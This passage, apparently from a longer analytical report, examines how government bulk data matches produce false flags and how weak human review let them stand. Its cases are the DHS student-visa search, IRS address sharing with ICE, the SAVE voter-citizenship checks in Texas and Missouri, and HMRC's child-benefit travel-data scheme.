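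A reliable identity number in both files makes this fairly easy. Without one, the program has to rely on details that strangers can share, and the number of chance matches grows with the size of both files:

false hits ≈ records in file A × records in file B × chance that two strangers agree on every field

Comparing a file of 1 million people with a file of 10 million creates 10 trillion possible pairs. If two strangers agree on name and date of birth only once in a billion pairs, the program still produces about 10,000 false hits. Adding a field on which strangers agree one time in 100 would cut that to about 100. It would also discard some true matches, because clerks mistype entries and people change their names.

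Many systems score each pair of records instead of requiring every field to match, a method that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969. Agreement on a field adds log₂(m/u) points, where m is the probability that two records of the same person agree on that field and u is the probability that records of two different people do. A rare surname with m = 0.95 and u = 0.001 adds almost 10 points, while sex, with m = 0.98 and u = 0.5, adds about one. Disagreement subtracts points, and the program reports pairs that score above a threshold.

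The score measures only how likely it is that two records describe the same person. A clerk can often check that by comparing the records, without contacting anyone. Establishing whether the match justifies action is harder. A claimant in the prison file might have spent one night in a cell and gone home, and the clerk would need the release date and the benefit rule to know whether the stay affected the claim. The benefits agency knows the rule but may misread the prison's entry, and the prison service, which could explain the entry, has no reason to know the rule. An agency under pressure to clear a long list can easily end up checking only identity.

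### Why agencies search each other's files

Agencies argue that they cannot detect some kinds of ineligibility from their own records alone. Someone who claims the same benefit in two states may look eligible in each state's records, and only a comparison would reveal the double claim. A March 2025 executive order on "eliminating information silos" directed US agencies to share more of their data for this reason.

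The argument has some force in immigration too. A consular officer who issues a student visa cannot know that local police will arrest the student two years later. According to The Jerusalem Post, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would ask whether the government would have let the person in if it had known "this information" beforehand. Immigration officers may also have an old address for someone a judge has ordered to leave, while the tax authority has a newer one.

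These are good reasons to run a search, but they don't reduce the work needed afterwards. Adding another million people takes little extra computing, but every extra hit takes up a reviewer's time.

### The search of 1.3 million student records

In mid-March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) began comparing foreign students' records with the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), an FBI-run index. Much of what the public knows about the search comes from a one-hour hearing on 29 April in a lawsuit by a student, Akshar Patel. Judge Ana Reyes questioned Andre Watson, the DHS official who had also signed the letters about Öztürk and other campus activists. The transcript of *Patel v. Lyons* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a bulk query from someone who helped run it.

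Watson's staff called the project the Student Criminal Alien Initiative. He testified that it was not set out in writing anywhere.

| Stage | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Student records searched | Just under 1.3 million |
| Hits in the crime database | Over 16,000 |
| Hits after a first reduction | 13,900 |
| Names sent to the State Department | Just over 6,400 |
| Visas revoked | Over 3,000 |

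A hit did not mean that a student had committed a crime. Watson agreed that the database includes missing people and people who were arrested but never tried. *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, says the database also records crime victims' dealings with the police. When Reyes suggested that terminating students' records because of a hit alone would be inappropriate, Watson replied, "That's fair, but it's done on a case-by-case review".

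### What "case-by-case review" involved

Between 10 and 20 federal employees worked on the search for two to three weeks, with help from contractors. Computers ran the names in batches. Staff confirmed that each hit concerned the right student, sorted the hits by charge and outcome, and entered them in spreadsheets. They sent each spreadsheet to the State Department as they completed it.

If 20 employees spent 15 eight-hour days on nothing but the 16,000 hits, they had about nine minutes for each. Ten employees working for ten days would have had three minutes. These estimates from the staffing figures are rough, because contractors would have added some time and running the batches would have used some up. Three to nine minutes is enough to compare two dates of birth and read a short entry, but far too little to obtain a court file or hear from the student.

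Watson didn't know what the State Department did with the spreadsheets. "All of the names came back," he testified. The department had revoked the visas of more than 3,000 people, and the others had visas that were no longer valid. It told DHS to terminate both groups' records in SEVIS, the database that universities and the government use to track foreign students.

Emails about one batch show how quickly this could happen. Watson sent the State Department 735 names at 4:58 p.m. on 1 April. At 3:35 p.m. the next day, an official there replied with two lists. The first contained students with valid visas, and the official asked how DHS wanted to prioritise revoking those visas. The second contained students without valid visas, and the official asked DHS to terminate their SEVIS records. Fifteen minutes later, a DHS division chief ordered staff to terminate the records of everyone on both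 lists.

The State Department had held the list for less than 23 hours, so one person working through the night would have had under two minutes for each name. A large team could have spent longer, but the reply describes running the names "against our systems", which sounds like another database search. At DHS, the division chief had 15 minutes for 735 people, or about 1.2 seconds each, so he or she cannot have reconsidered individual cases before giving the order.

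Reyes said nobody had made an individualised determination about any of the students before DHS terminated their records. Watson said his staff had scrutinised each person's criminal history. Both accounts could be accurate if staff read the entries without having to decide whether they were serious enough to justify action.

AIP concludes that it is unclear whether review at either department spared anyone. Bloomberg Tax reported that DHS terminated nearly 5,000 students' records, about 1,400 fewer than the names it had referred. A careful reviewer may have spared some of the other 1,400 students, but others may have already graduated, or DHS may not have reached their names before it stopped.

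### The right person and the wrong decision

The reviewers seem to have been good at spotting false matches. AIP attributes the fall from about 16,000 hits to 6,400 to the removal of false matches, which would mean that roughly 60 per cent of the original hits concerned the wrong person. The government later found another 23 false matches in what its lawyer called a quality control effort. If the earlier removals were all correct, reviewers had caught 9,600 of 9,623 false matches, or 99.8 per cent.

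That check covered only whether the student and the person in the crime database were the same, so Patel's case would have counted as correct. Police in Texas had stopped him for speeding in 2018 and cited him for reckless driving, and the court later dismissed the charge. The entry DHS sent to the State Department included the words "case dismissed".

Unlike Ruth's reviewers, Patel's had a strong reason to reject the flag in the record in front of them, without needing to request payslips or telephone a court. Automation bias might explain why someone overlooked those two words in one file. A simpler explanation for a whole spreadsheet of such cases is that nobody had told the staff to remove dismissed charges. A one-line filter could have removed them, or at least set those cases aside for a closer look.

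The government's best reply is that visa decisions are discretionary and that an arrest can matter even without a conviction. Watson pointed out that the court had dismissed Patel's charge only after he met the terms of an agreement. But Patel had told government agencies about the incident at least twice when applying to stay, and they had let him remain. In Patel's case, then, the government had already answered Rubio's question about what it would have done had it known.

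Patel had no visa to revoke, since he had changed to student status after entering the country on a visa that later expired. The government's lawyer told Reyes that Patel had been lawfully present throughout. Yet his SEVIS entry gave "failure to maintain status" as the reason for termination and referred to a criminal hit or visa revocation. The lawyer admitted that this reason was the wrong choice from the drop-down menu. He guessed that someone had picked it because it was the only option with space to type details of the hit.

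DHS described a SEVIS termination as a "red flag" that prompted a university to look into a student's status. Reyes asked why DHS had not simply written to the universities. A letter would have left the student's record active during the inquiry, but a termination could lead a university to bar the student from classes before anyone had checked. Patel's lawyer said none of his roughly 125 clients had received a warning.

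### How the courts responded

About 60 lawsuits by students were under way across the country by the time of the hearing. A federal judge in Georgia ordered the government to restore several students' records on 18 April, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In Patel's case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia barred ICE from changing his record solely because of the dismissed charge. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia granted another student a temporary restraining order on 23 April.

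The government reversed course on 25 April, when ICE said it would reactivate the records and would not change them solely because of the crime-database search. The next day it issued a policy allowing staff to terminate a record after confirming that the State Department had revoked the student's visa. Reyes said at the hearing that "we can all agree" the terminations were arbitrary and capricious, the legal phrase for a decision without adequate reasons. She did not formally rule that way and instead pressed the two sides to settle Patel's case.

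On 22 May a judge in California issued a nationwide injunction barring DHS from undoing the reactivations, according to AIP's guide. In March 2026 a judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss most of a separate challenge. She found that the government had restored the records in response to a "torrent of lawsuits", and that restoring them was not enough to make the case moot.

The State Department did not restore the visas it had revoked. This limits what the students gained, because courts generally will not review a visa revocation, and the new policy allows a revocation to justify terminating a student's record. Lawyers told Bloomberg Tax that the government was relying on this protection from court review. If they are right, the weakest part of the review, a State Department database search that took less than a day, is now also the hardest to challenge.

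### What tax law requires before the IRS shares an address

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had a stronger legal safeguard. Since 1976, federal law has made tax information confidential unless a specific exception applies. One exception, section 6103(i)(2) of the tax code, lets the IRS give certain information to another agency for a non-tax criminal investigation. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly sets out the conditions in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). The head of the agency or its inspector general must ask in writing, give the taxpayer's name and address, identify the law that authorises the investigation, and explain why the information is relevant. The IRS may disclose it only to officials "personally and directly engaged" in that investigation, who may use it for nothing else.

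These conditions assume that a case already exists. Investigators working on a case can easily say who the person is and why they need the address, but an agency that wants to update a million records will find that much harder.

ICE asked three times in 2025.

| Request | People covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 700,000 | The IRS refused |
| Mid-June | Over 7 million | The IRS refused |
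| 27 June | 1.28 million | The IRS disclosed 47,289 addresses |

The IRS's refusals are good evidence of meaningful review. Its officials checked ICE's first two requests against the statute and decided that neither complied. The second request covered ICE's "full alien population", and an ICE official admitted that its main purpose was "to enrich" the agency's data with recent addresses.

The official who had overseen the second refusal, whom the judge calls A.D., was also supposed to examine the third request. Treasury officials told IRS staff to seek approval from someone else, who gave it the same day. The documents don't show how that person decided to approve the request. A.D. had the expertise to find a legal defect but no power to make the agency listen the next time. Stuart Wilson's memo about Öztürk had failed to stop her case for a similar reason.

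ICE named a single employee as personally and directly engaged in all of the roughly 1.28 million investigations. At one minute each, they would have taken that employee more than ten years of full-time work. The government argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation "that starts with a high-level view of agency data". Kollar-Kotelly rejected this reading because the statute's wording excludes someone who merely passes the information on.

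### A zip code in place of an address

The IRS's matching method weakened the safeguard further. Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that in 42,695 cases, about 90 per cent of the total, the IRS matched people by name and taxpayer number, then sent ICE their last known address without comparing it with the one ICE had supplied. The program checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, the length of an American zip code. "Any random five or nine digits" would do, according to the appeals court opinion quoted in Law & Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. Some of ICE's entries read "Unknown Address".

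A name and taxpayer number together identify someone quite reliably, probably better than a name and address would. As in the student search, the agency may have matched people correctly even though it skipped a different check that the law required. An IRS official estimated that fewer than 5 per cent of the disclosures, or about 2,400 at most, rested on incomplete or insufficient addresses. That is an estimate of defective requests, and nobody has published a count of people whom ICE was wrong to look for.

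An accurate match can still produce a useless or harmful address. The last address on a tax return may now belong to another family, and officers who act on it will knock on that family's door. ICE could also use an address for a purpose that the statute forbids. Kollar-Kotelly found an imminent risk that ICE would use the addresses for deportation, which is a civil matter. She wrote that for someone facing deportation, "no piece of information presents a greater risk".

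### Two appeals with different answers

In November 2025 Kollar-Kotelly suspended the address-sharing policy and ordered the IRS to comply strictly with the statute. In February 2026, after the IRS admitted to the defective requests, she found that it had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times", according to Fortune's *The IRS turned over confidential taxpayer info to ICE approximately 42,695 times* (2026). A judge in Massachusetts separately barred ICE and DHS from using the information they had received.

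The government did win one appeal that month, in a different case. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled that the underlying agreement between the two agencies was probably lawful (Edwards, 2026). The statute allows the IRS to disclose addresses without a court order, and its text does not limit how many an agency can request. Bloomberg Government's *IRS Info Sharing for ICE Enforcement Withstands Court Appeal* reports that the government's lawyer had conceded that sharing on this scale was unprecedented. In a brief in the Massachusetts case, the government went further and said that sharing is mandatory once a valid request arrives, according to Thomson Reuters' *Gov urges 1st Circuit to lift block on IRS-ICE data sharing*.

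On 8 September 2026 another panel of the same court upheld Kollar-Kotelly's order (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The two decisions are compatible because the first panel considered only the text of the agreement, which repeats the statute's conditions. The second panel examined the procedure that the IRS actually used, which had two faults that an auditor reading only the agreement would have missed. It did not require a real address, and it did not limit disclosure to officials working on each case.

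The government's appeal in the Massachusetts case reached the First Circuit on 7 October. The judges repeatedly suggested that the government's reading could let it target almost anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

Bulk sharing can also make the source database worse, because the IRS loses addresses as well as revenue if people stop filing. Kollar-Kotelly accepted evidence that immigrants had become less willing to seek help with their taxes after learning of the policy. Shaw reports in *Members of Congress tell court IRS unlawfully gave ICE bulk addresses* that dozens of advocacy organisations told members of Congress the sharing undermines voluntary tax compliance.

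### Lists of Medicaid enrollees

In August 2025 the federal agency that oversees Medicaid began sending states monthly lists of enrollees whose citizenship or immigration status it could not confirm in federal databases. State caseworkers had to check each person and end coverage for anyone ineligible. Governments have run similar queries on voter rolls and child benefit records.

A failure to confirm someone's status is weaker evidence than a match in a crime database. The person may be ineligible, but a name may also be spelled differently in two files, or an immigration record may predate the person's citizenship. Even a correct immigration record may not establish whether Medicaid could pay for someone's care, because the program can cover emergency treatment for immigrants who don't qualify for full coverage.

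Caseworkers were better placed to review flags than the officials who handled the student spreadsheets. They had people's applications, could ask for documents such as a passport or naturalisation certificate, and had a fairly specific rule to apply. KFF Health News reported in early 2026 that the first states to share their results had found few ineligible people among the names they received. That suggests the flags had low precision, although some states may still have been working through their lists.

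To interpret such results, an auditor would need to know why each person lost coverage. If a caseworker established that someone was ineligible, the flag was correct. But the state may record the same outcome for someone who didn't answer a letter, without having learned anything about their immigration status.

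## The same kind of flag under stronger and weaker checks

The Medicaid lists show what states found with the checks they had, but not what a better or worse review would have found. Two other bulk queries give better evidence on this, because the checks changed while the kind of flag stayed much the same. One looked for noncitizens on American voter rolls, and the other, by Britain's tax authority, looked for parents who had moved abroad and were still claiming child benefit. Neither was an experiment, and other things changed along with the checks in both programmes.

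### Why SAVE misses new citizens

Agencies long used the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements tool, or SAVE, mainly to check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. It belongs to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of DHS. Election officials could search it only if they had a voter's DHS identity number, which registration forms don't ask for. They also had to pay for each search.

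In March 2025 President Trump ordered DHS to give states free access to federal citizenship data. USCIS added Social Security records so a state could upload its whole voter roll and search by full or partial Social Security number. A USCIS official later said his team "tested it and deployed it to our users in two weeks", according to an investigation published by The Texas Tribune and ProPublica.

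SAVE first checks Social Security's citizenship records. Immigrants often get a Social Security number well before they become citizens, and their file may still describe them as foreign years later. If the file doesn't show that someone is a citizen, DHS searches other databases, but it can fail to find the person there. Some of the most accurate information was in DHS's own records, which SAVE could search only with an identity number that states usually lack. SAVE could therefore report a naturalised voter as a noncitizen even though DHS held proof of her citizenship.

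The Washington Times (2026) reports that USCIS has described two other common errors besides those involving naturalisation. Some people were born abroad as citizens but never obtained an official record of their citizenship. Others came as children with green cards and became citizens automatically through a parent, but nobody updated their files.

A clerk who rechecks the same Social Security entry will not find any of these mistakes. A passport, a naturalisation certificate or a copy of either in another agency's files would usually settle the question in minutes.

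### Texas sends its list to the counties

Texas ran its entire roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE and announced in late October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens. The secretary of state's office sent the names to county election officials without first checking them against Texas Department of Public Safety (DPS) records. DPS issues driving licences and keeps copies of the citizenship or immigration documents that applicants show. A spokesperson for the secretary of state said the office was not an investigative agency.

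Counties were supposed to investigate each voter and write to anyone whose citizenship they could not confirm. Many did not know how to investigate. Some asked DPS, while others simply sent letters demanding proof. If a voter did not reply within 30 days, the default was to cancel the registration, although some clerks decided not to cancel a registration only because the voter had not replied.

| County | Voters flagged | Confirmed as citizens | Share |
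|---|---|---|---|
| Travis | 97 | 65 | 67% |
| Denton | 84 | 12 | 14% |
| Moore | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Potter | 9 | 3 | 33% |
| Duval | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Erath | 3 | 2 | 67% |

These counties are not a random sample, and some of the numbers are very small. Across the 97 counties that gave the journalists usable data, a little over 5 per cent of flagged voters had been confirmed as citizens by February 2026. That figure was a minimum, because it left out citizens who had not answered a letter and whose documents nobody had looked up.

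In Denton County, staff got clear answers about 26 of the 84 people flagged. Twelve proved that they were citizens. The other 14 had stated on their registration forms that they were not, and election workers had registered them anyway. Nobody had established the status of the remaining 58, so the share of the county's flags that were wrong could be anywhere from 14 per cent, if all 58 were noncitizens, to 83 per cent, if all were citizens. The county's elections administrator removed those who missed the deadline, as the state had instructed, but told the journalists that his "gut feeling" was that most were citizens.

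In December 2025, Travis County learned that 11 of its 97 flagged voters had already proved their citizenship to DPS. By May 2026, the county put the number of confirmed citizens at 65, in a filing described by The Washington Times. The reason for the increase is unclear.

On 4 May 2026, more than six months after announcing the list, the secretary of state's office asked DPS to check all of it. DPS finished on 16 June. According to The Texas Tribune, the state elections director then told counties to reinstate voters whose documents DPS had found, without waiting for them to apply. By mid-September, officials had confirmed that nearly 600 flagged voters, about 22 per cent of the list, were citizens, and had referred 117 people for investigation over noncitizen voting (Contreras, 2026, *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people*).

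By February, the journalists had identified at least 87 citizens on the list, about one in seven of those the state eventually confirmed. Eighty of the 177 counties with flagged voters had not supplied usable data, and many clerks were still working, so that share is not a fair measure of the counties' catch rate. The comparison does show that a state database held evidence of many wrong flags from the beginning, and that DPS took six weeks to search it. Nobody has published how many citizens lost their registrations before that search. State law lets these voters restore their registrations immediately by showing proof of citizenship, even at a polling place, but they must have the document with them.

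The elections director defended SAVE by saying that most of its data agreed with DPS's. That is limited evidence that the data is right, because someone who got a licence with a green card and later naturalised may appear as a noncitizen in both files. In April, Jane Nelson, then secretary of state, had warned federal officials in a letter quoted by PolitiFact that some licence records "inaccurately reflect a person's current citizenship status". About 2,000 people on the list have been neither confirmed as citizens nor referred for investigation, so the true share of wrong flags could be well above 22 per cent.

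### Missouri's list shrinks

Missouri searched for only about 6,000 voters whom officials already had reason to suspect. This may have lowered precision, although searching a suspicious group normally raises it. If officials suspected people because old records showed them as foreign, the group would have contained many naturalised citizens, the people SAVE is most likely to get wrong.

In early November 2025, before counties had seen any names, USCIS told Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and sent amended results. Missouri then gave counties the corrected lists. The lists for seven of the ten most populous counties contained more than 1,200 people. The secretary of state's office said it would verify SAVE's findings, but in the meantime it told clerks to temporarily block everyone on the lists from voting.

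Clerks objected almost immediately. In Boone County, Brianna Lennon checked the registration form of the second person on her list and saw from the initials that one of her staff had registered him at his naturalisation ceremony. On a group call, other clerks said they had found neighbours and colleagues on their lists. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice and left its flagged voters' status unchanged. In December, about 70 clerks from both parties wrote to the speaker of the state House that there were better ways to keep noncitizens off the rolls.

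In January 2026 the state sent out revised lists and told counties to restore the voters whom SAVE had flagged in error.

| County | First list | Revised list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County | 691 | 133 | 558 (81%) |
| Boone County | 74 | 33 | 41 (55%) |

Better data is a likelier explanation than the clerks' review for the correction of 558 wrong flags in St. Louis County. A clerk can recognise a neighbour or someone her office registered, but clerks in a large suburban county couldn't clear hundreds of strangers that way. When a Missouri official asked why a voter had changed from noncitizen to citizen between two searches, USCIS answered that DHS had since gained access to passport records. Missouri's spokesperson did not specify what had prompted the revision.

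The clerks' review showed within days that the lists were unreliable, and it gave some election officials a reason to refuse to suspend anyone before the facts were known. In the city of St. Louis, that refusal protected citizens whom nobody had yet identified. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, conceded that it was a "good point" to ask whether his office should have barred people from voting before checking.

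Missouri therefore provides good evidence about the flags but very little about how often the reviewers caught errors. If everyone removed in January was a citizen, at most 19 per cent of the people on St. Louis County's first list were noncitizens. The share could be lower, because the 133 people who remained were only potential noncitizens. To measure what the clerks contributed, an auditor would need a record of the names each clerk had challenged before the new data arrived.

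### An accuracy rate that is not precision

USCIS reported to Congress that SAVE's accuracy was 99 per cent in 2024 and 98 per cent in 2025, and it lowered its target from 99 to 97 per cent. According to The Washington Times, these rates are the share of manual checks that USCIS staff got right. Staff make these checks when SAVE's records conflict with someone's claim to be a citizen. On that account, the rates don't measure the share of flagged voters who are noncitizens.

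A high accuracy rate can go with low precision, as in the invented search of 10 million records for fraud. If staff checked 9,800 citizens and 200 noncitizens and were right 98 per cent of the time about each group, they would report 196 people from each as noncitizens, and half of their flags would be wrong. USCIS has not published the proportions of citizens and noncitizens in its manual checks, so outsiders cannot calculate precision from the 98 per cent figure. It is also unclear whether a check counts as accurate when staff correctly read an out-of-date record.

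Opponents of the tool can misuse the rate too. It applies only to the names that staff checked by hand, but The Washington Times cites the number of queries when it writes that a fall of one percentage point amounts to thousands of wrongly flagged citizens. States had run some 60 million voter names by then, far more than staff had checked by hand.

Both sides can cite an accurate figure from Texas. The nearly 600 confirmed wrong flags amount to about one in every 30,000 registered voters, a low error rate for the roll as a whole, but also to more than one in five of the people who had to prove that they could vote. An election official deciding what to do with a list of flagged voters needs the second figure. In December 2026, *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) described an examination of the tool's effectiveness that also found that 22 per cent of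 flagged people were citizens.

### The case for the tool, and the court orders

SAVE does find noncitizens on voter rolls. The 14 people in Denton County who had openly declared that they were not citizens should never have been registered, and the county might not have found its mistake without the tool. At least seven states identified noncitizens on their rolls in the first months of 2026, according to *7 States Uncovered Noncitizen Voter Registrations as SAVE Act Debate Heightens* (Lucas, 2026). Earlier searches were far worse. PolitiFact recounts that Florida once drew up a list of about 180,000 potential noncitizens and cut it to 85 after closer scrutiny. Texas abandoned a similar effort in 2019 after it misidentified thousands of citizens.

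In the first seven states to publish results, however, SAVE flagged only about 4,200 of roughly 35 million registered voters, or about 0.01 per cent, and that count includes errors. DHS counted 2,549 noncitizen registrants in Georgia, a figure repeated in Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026). In *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all*, Groves (2026) cites the secretary of state's office as saying that most of them had applied to register but were still in "pending" status. These applicants had never been on the rolls, so they had no registration to cancel even where SAVE was right about their citizenship.

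Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, argues that the tool only reports whether it can verify someone, and that states must decide what to do next. Flags should work that way, but Texas passed the decision to its counties, which had the least access to federal records. Broderick has also said that people SAVE flags as noncitizens are referred to DHS for possible criminal investigation. By March 2026, DHS investigators had received more than 20,000 names, so a wrong flag can have consequences that a county clerk cannot reverse.

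In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the overhauled SAVE tool, holding that it violated privacy and voting rights. In July another judge ordered DHS to restore access for Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio under an earlier settlement. In late September the Supreme Court let states resume using SAVE for the time being (Swenson, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database*). Five weeks before the midterm elections, the search had not led to large purges (National Memo, 2026, *False Alarm! Trump's DHS Minions Find Nearly Zero Noncitizen Illegal Voters*). Voting rights groups and Texas voters had filed a separate suit in March over the state's failure to check its own licence records first, and it was still pending that summer.

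### Parents who seemed to have left Britain

The British programme allows a closer comparison because one agency put the same kind of flag through two versions of its process, and an outside auditor counted the outcomes of both.

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose their entitlement, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2021 it began talks with the Home Office about using international travel records to find parents who had left. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC sent the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and national insurance numbers, and the Home Office identified those who appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

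The travel records come mainly from details that airlines submit before departure, so they show only that someone planned to fly. One family never boarded after their child had a seizure at the departure gate, but they appeared to have emigrated, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. At first, the search also covered only flights. A mother who flew to Spain and came home by ferry would appear not to have returned, as would one who flew back to Dublin and drove over the border to Belfast.

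HMRC knew that the data could not establish where anyone lived. In its pilot, from March to December 2024, experienced compliance staff first checked records from Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which British employers deduct tax from wages, for evidence of continuing employment. These records were independent of what airlines reported, but interpreting them required judgement because a pension or a foreign employer can also appear in them. The payroll check removed 12 per cent of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. For the rest, staff opened an enquiry, suspended the payment and asked for proof of residence.

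### What changed in the rollout

HMRC planned to use experienced staff again for the expanded search in August 2025. They were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff, and it judged the payroll check too complicated for them. A workshop of operational and policy staff had agreed in May to move the check to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for approving the change, and nobody formally assessed its risks.

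By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It told the auditors that it had not automated these decisions, because a member of staff suspended each payment. Staff had also handled every case in the pilot, but they no longer saw the payroll evidence that could have stopped a wrong flag at this step.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
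| Cleared by payroll check before suspension | 527 (13%) | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The payroll check's share for the pilot is 13 per cent here and 12 per cent above because the table leaves out 79 matches that HMRC removed for other reasons, such as the claimant's death.

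As calls from claimants increased in October, HMRC trained the temporary staff to carry out a simpler payroll check on people whose payments it had already stopped. By mid-November that check had restored 5,327 payments. This is the best available estimate of the harm from dropping the original check, since those families would probably have kept their money if HMRC had run the simpler check before stopping payments. The estimate is approximate because, as Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) said in *Child Benefit*, a written answer to Parliament, HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent in evidence themselves.

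Restoring the check to its original place would have prevented some of the wrong suspensions, but more than 8,800 other eligible claimants would still have lost their payments for a time, because payroll records don't cover people who are self-employed or live on benefits. The pilot's stronger review had the same weakness. It eventually cleared 1,938 people, but the payroll check caught only 527 of those wrong flags (about 27 per cent) before they did any harm.

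### Why the share of ineligible claimants fell

Confirmed ineligibility fell from 54 per cent of matches in the pilot to 38 per cent in the rollout. Moving the payroll check can't explain the fall by itself, because both percentages count everyone the check cleared, whether before or after the suspension. If HMRC had run the same checks on the same matches in a different order, the final share of ineligible claimants would have been the same, although far more eligible parents would have lost money during the process.

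Both the flags and the standard of proof changed between the pilot and the rollout. The pilot used travel data from the previous 12 months, while the rollout used data from the previous five years. HMRC had not planned this change and discovered it only after the rollout began. A family that spent four months abroad in 2021 and came home would be flagged under the longer window but not the shorter one. Some matches concerned children born after the supposed absence. It is uncertain how much the longer window affected the flags. It should have produced more matches, but HMRC said it overlooked the change because the match rate was about the same as before.

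HMRC's explanation is that it made eligibility easier to prove. From the end of October 2025, claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents. Until then, people travelling to most European countries had received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The National Audit Office agrees that telephone confirmation probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC says the simplified payroll check also favoured claimants.

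Easier proof could have made the results less or more accurate. Some parents who had moved abroad may have regained the benefit, but the pilot's stricter standard also produced wrong decisions. The Detail reports that about 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal. Those reversals would explain why early accounts make the pilot sound more successful than the auditors' figures do. According to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*, HMRC's annual report said that 15 investigators had removed 2,600 people from the benefit. Subtracting 14 per cent from 2,600 leaves about 2,240, almost exactly the number in the auditors' table.

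The comparison is strong evidence that dropping an independent check exposed thousands more eligible families to a suspension. It can't show how much the temporary staff's inexperience contributed, because HMRC changed the staff and the check together. It also doesn't establish that the rollout's flags were less precise than the pilot's, since nobody has re-examined samples from both under the same standard.

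### Was it 59 per cent or 71 per cent?

Sources differ on the share of suspended claimants whom HMRC later cleared. The National Audit Office puts it at 59 per cent. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that 71 per cent (17,048 of the 23,794 people) had their payments back by the end of December (Dunton, 2026, *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*). A parliamentary committee still cited "over 70%" when it called for evidence that summer.

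HMRC's analysts found that the higher figure wrongly included cases that staff had assessed but never opened, according to a summary of Marks's March letter in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected number of people cleared by the end of December was 12,800. By late July it had reached about 14,400, or 61 per cent of closed cases, according to a later letter to MPs (Marks, 2026).

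That letter also shows why an auditor should be careful with unfinished cases.

| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

Among the cases closed by December, precision was 8 per cent, about a fifth of the final figure. Eligible parents wanted their money back and replied quickly, while most findings of ineligibility came in January and February.

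Many of those later findings are probably based on people's failure to reply. Marks told MPs in January that people in the cases still open had not answered letters or calls, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. A failure to reply is better evidence here than it was in Michigan's unemployment system, because a parent who has emigrated is less likely to see a letter sent to a British address, and one still in Britain will probably notice when a regular payment stops. But it isn't proof, because HMRC couldn't have distinguished a parent who had emigrated from one who was ill or couldn't face the questionnaire.

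Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there and confirmed that 744 of them (90 per cent) were eligible. An HMRC director told MPs that the pilot had probably looked at only about 140 Northern Irish cases, which may have been too few to reveal the problem with Dublin airport.

### The savings and the restart

HMRC estimates that the rollout's first 23,794 enquiries still saved about £60 million before costs, although it had assumed £128 million for the year. From the pilot it had projected savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent, compared with the minimum of £3 that the government usually looks for. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants. That sum is a poor measure of the total harm, since people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything. HMRC had also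 handled more than 22,500 calls from people affected by the search.

HMRC restarted enquiries in March 2026, with 50 new ones a week. It put the payroll check back at the beginning, added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and excluded people from Northern Ireland who had travelled through the Republic. Payments now continue for at least a month while the claimant gathers evidence. If the claimant doesn't reply, HMRC suspends payments and waits another month before making a decision.

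By 27 July HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries and found almost half of the claimants in those closed cases ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the 39 per cent in the first rollout. The new process does seem to select cases better, but the comparison is premature because five in six enquiries are still open. If ineligible claimants again take longer to identify, the final share will be higher than half. But eligible claimants' cases may not close first this time, because parents who are still being paid have less reason to hurry.

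Marks also told MPs that the savings would fall short of the original estimate. To recover some of the shortfall, HMRC is considering looking further back in the travel records, this time with a safeguard for absences that ended before the benefit began. If it lengthens the window for a random half of new matches and applies the same checks to all of them, it could learn how much the five-year window affected the first rollout.

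## How to build a review that can stop a wrong flag

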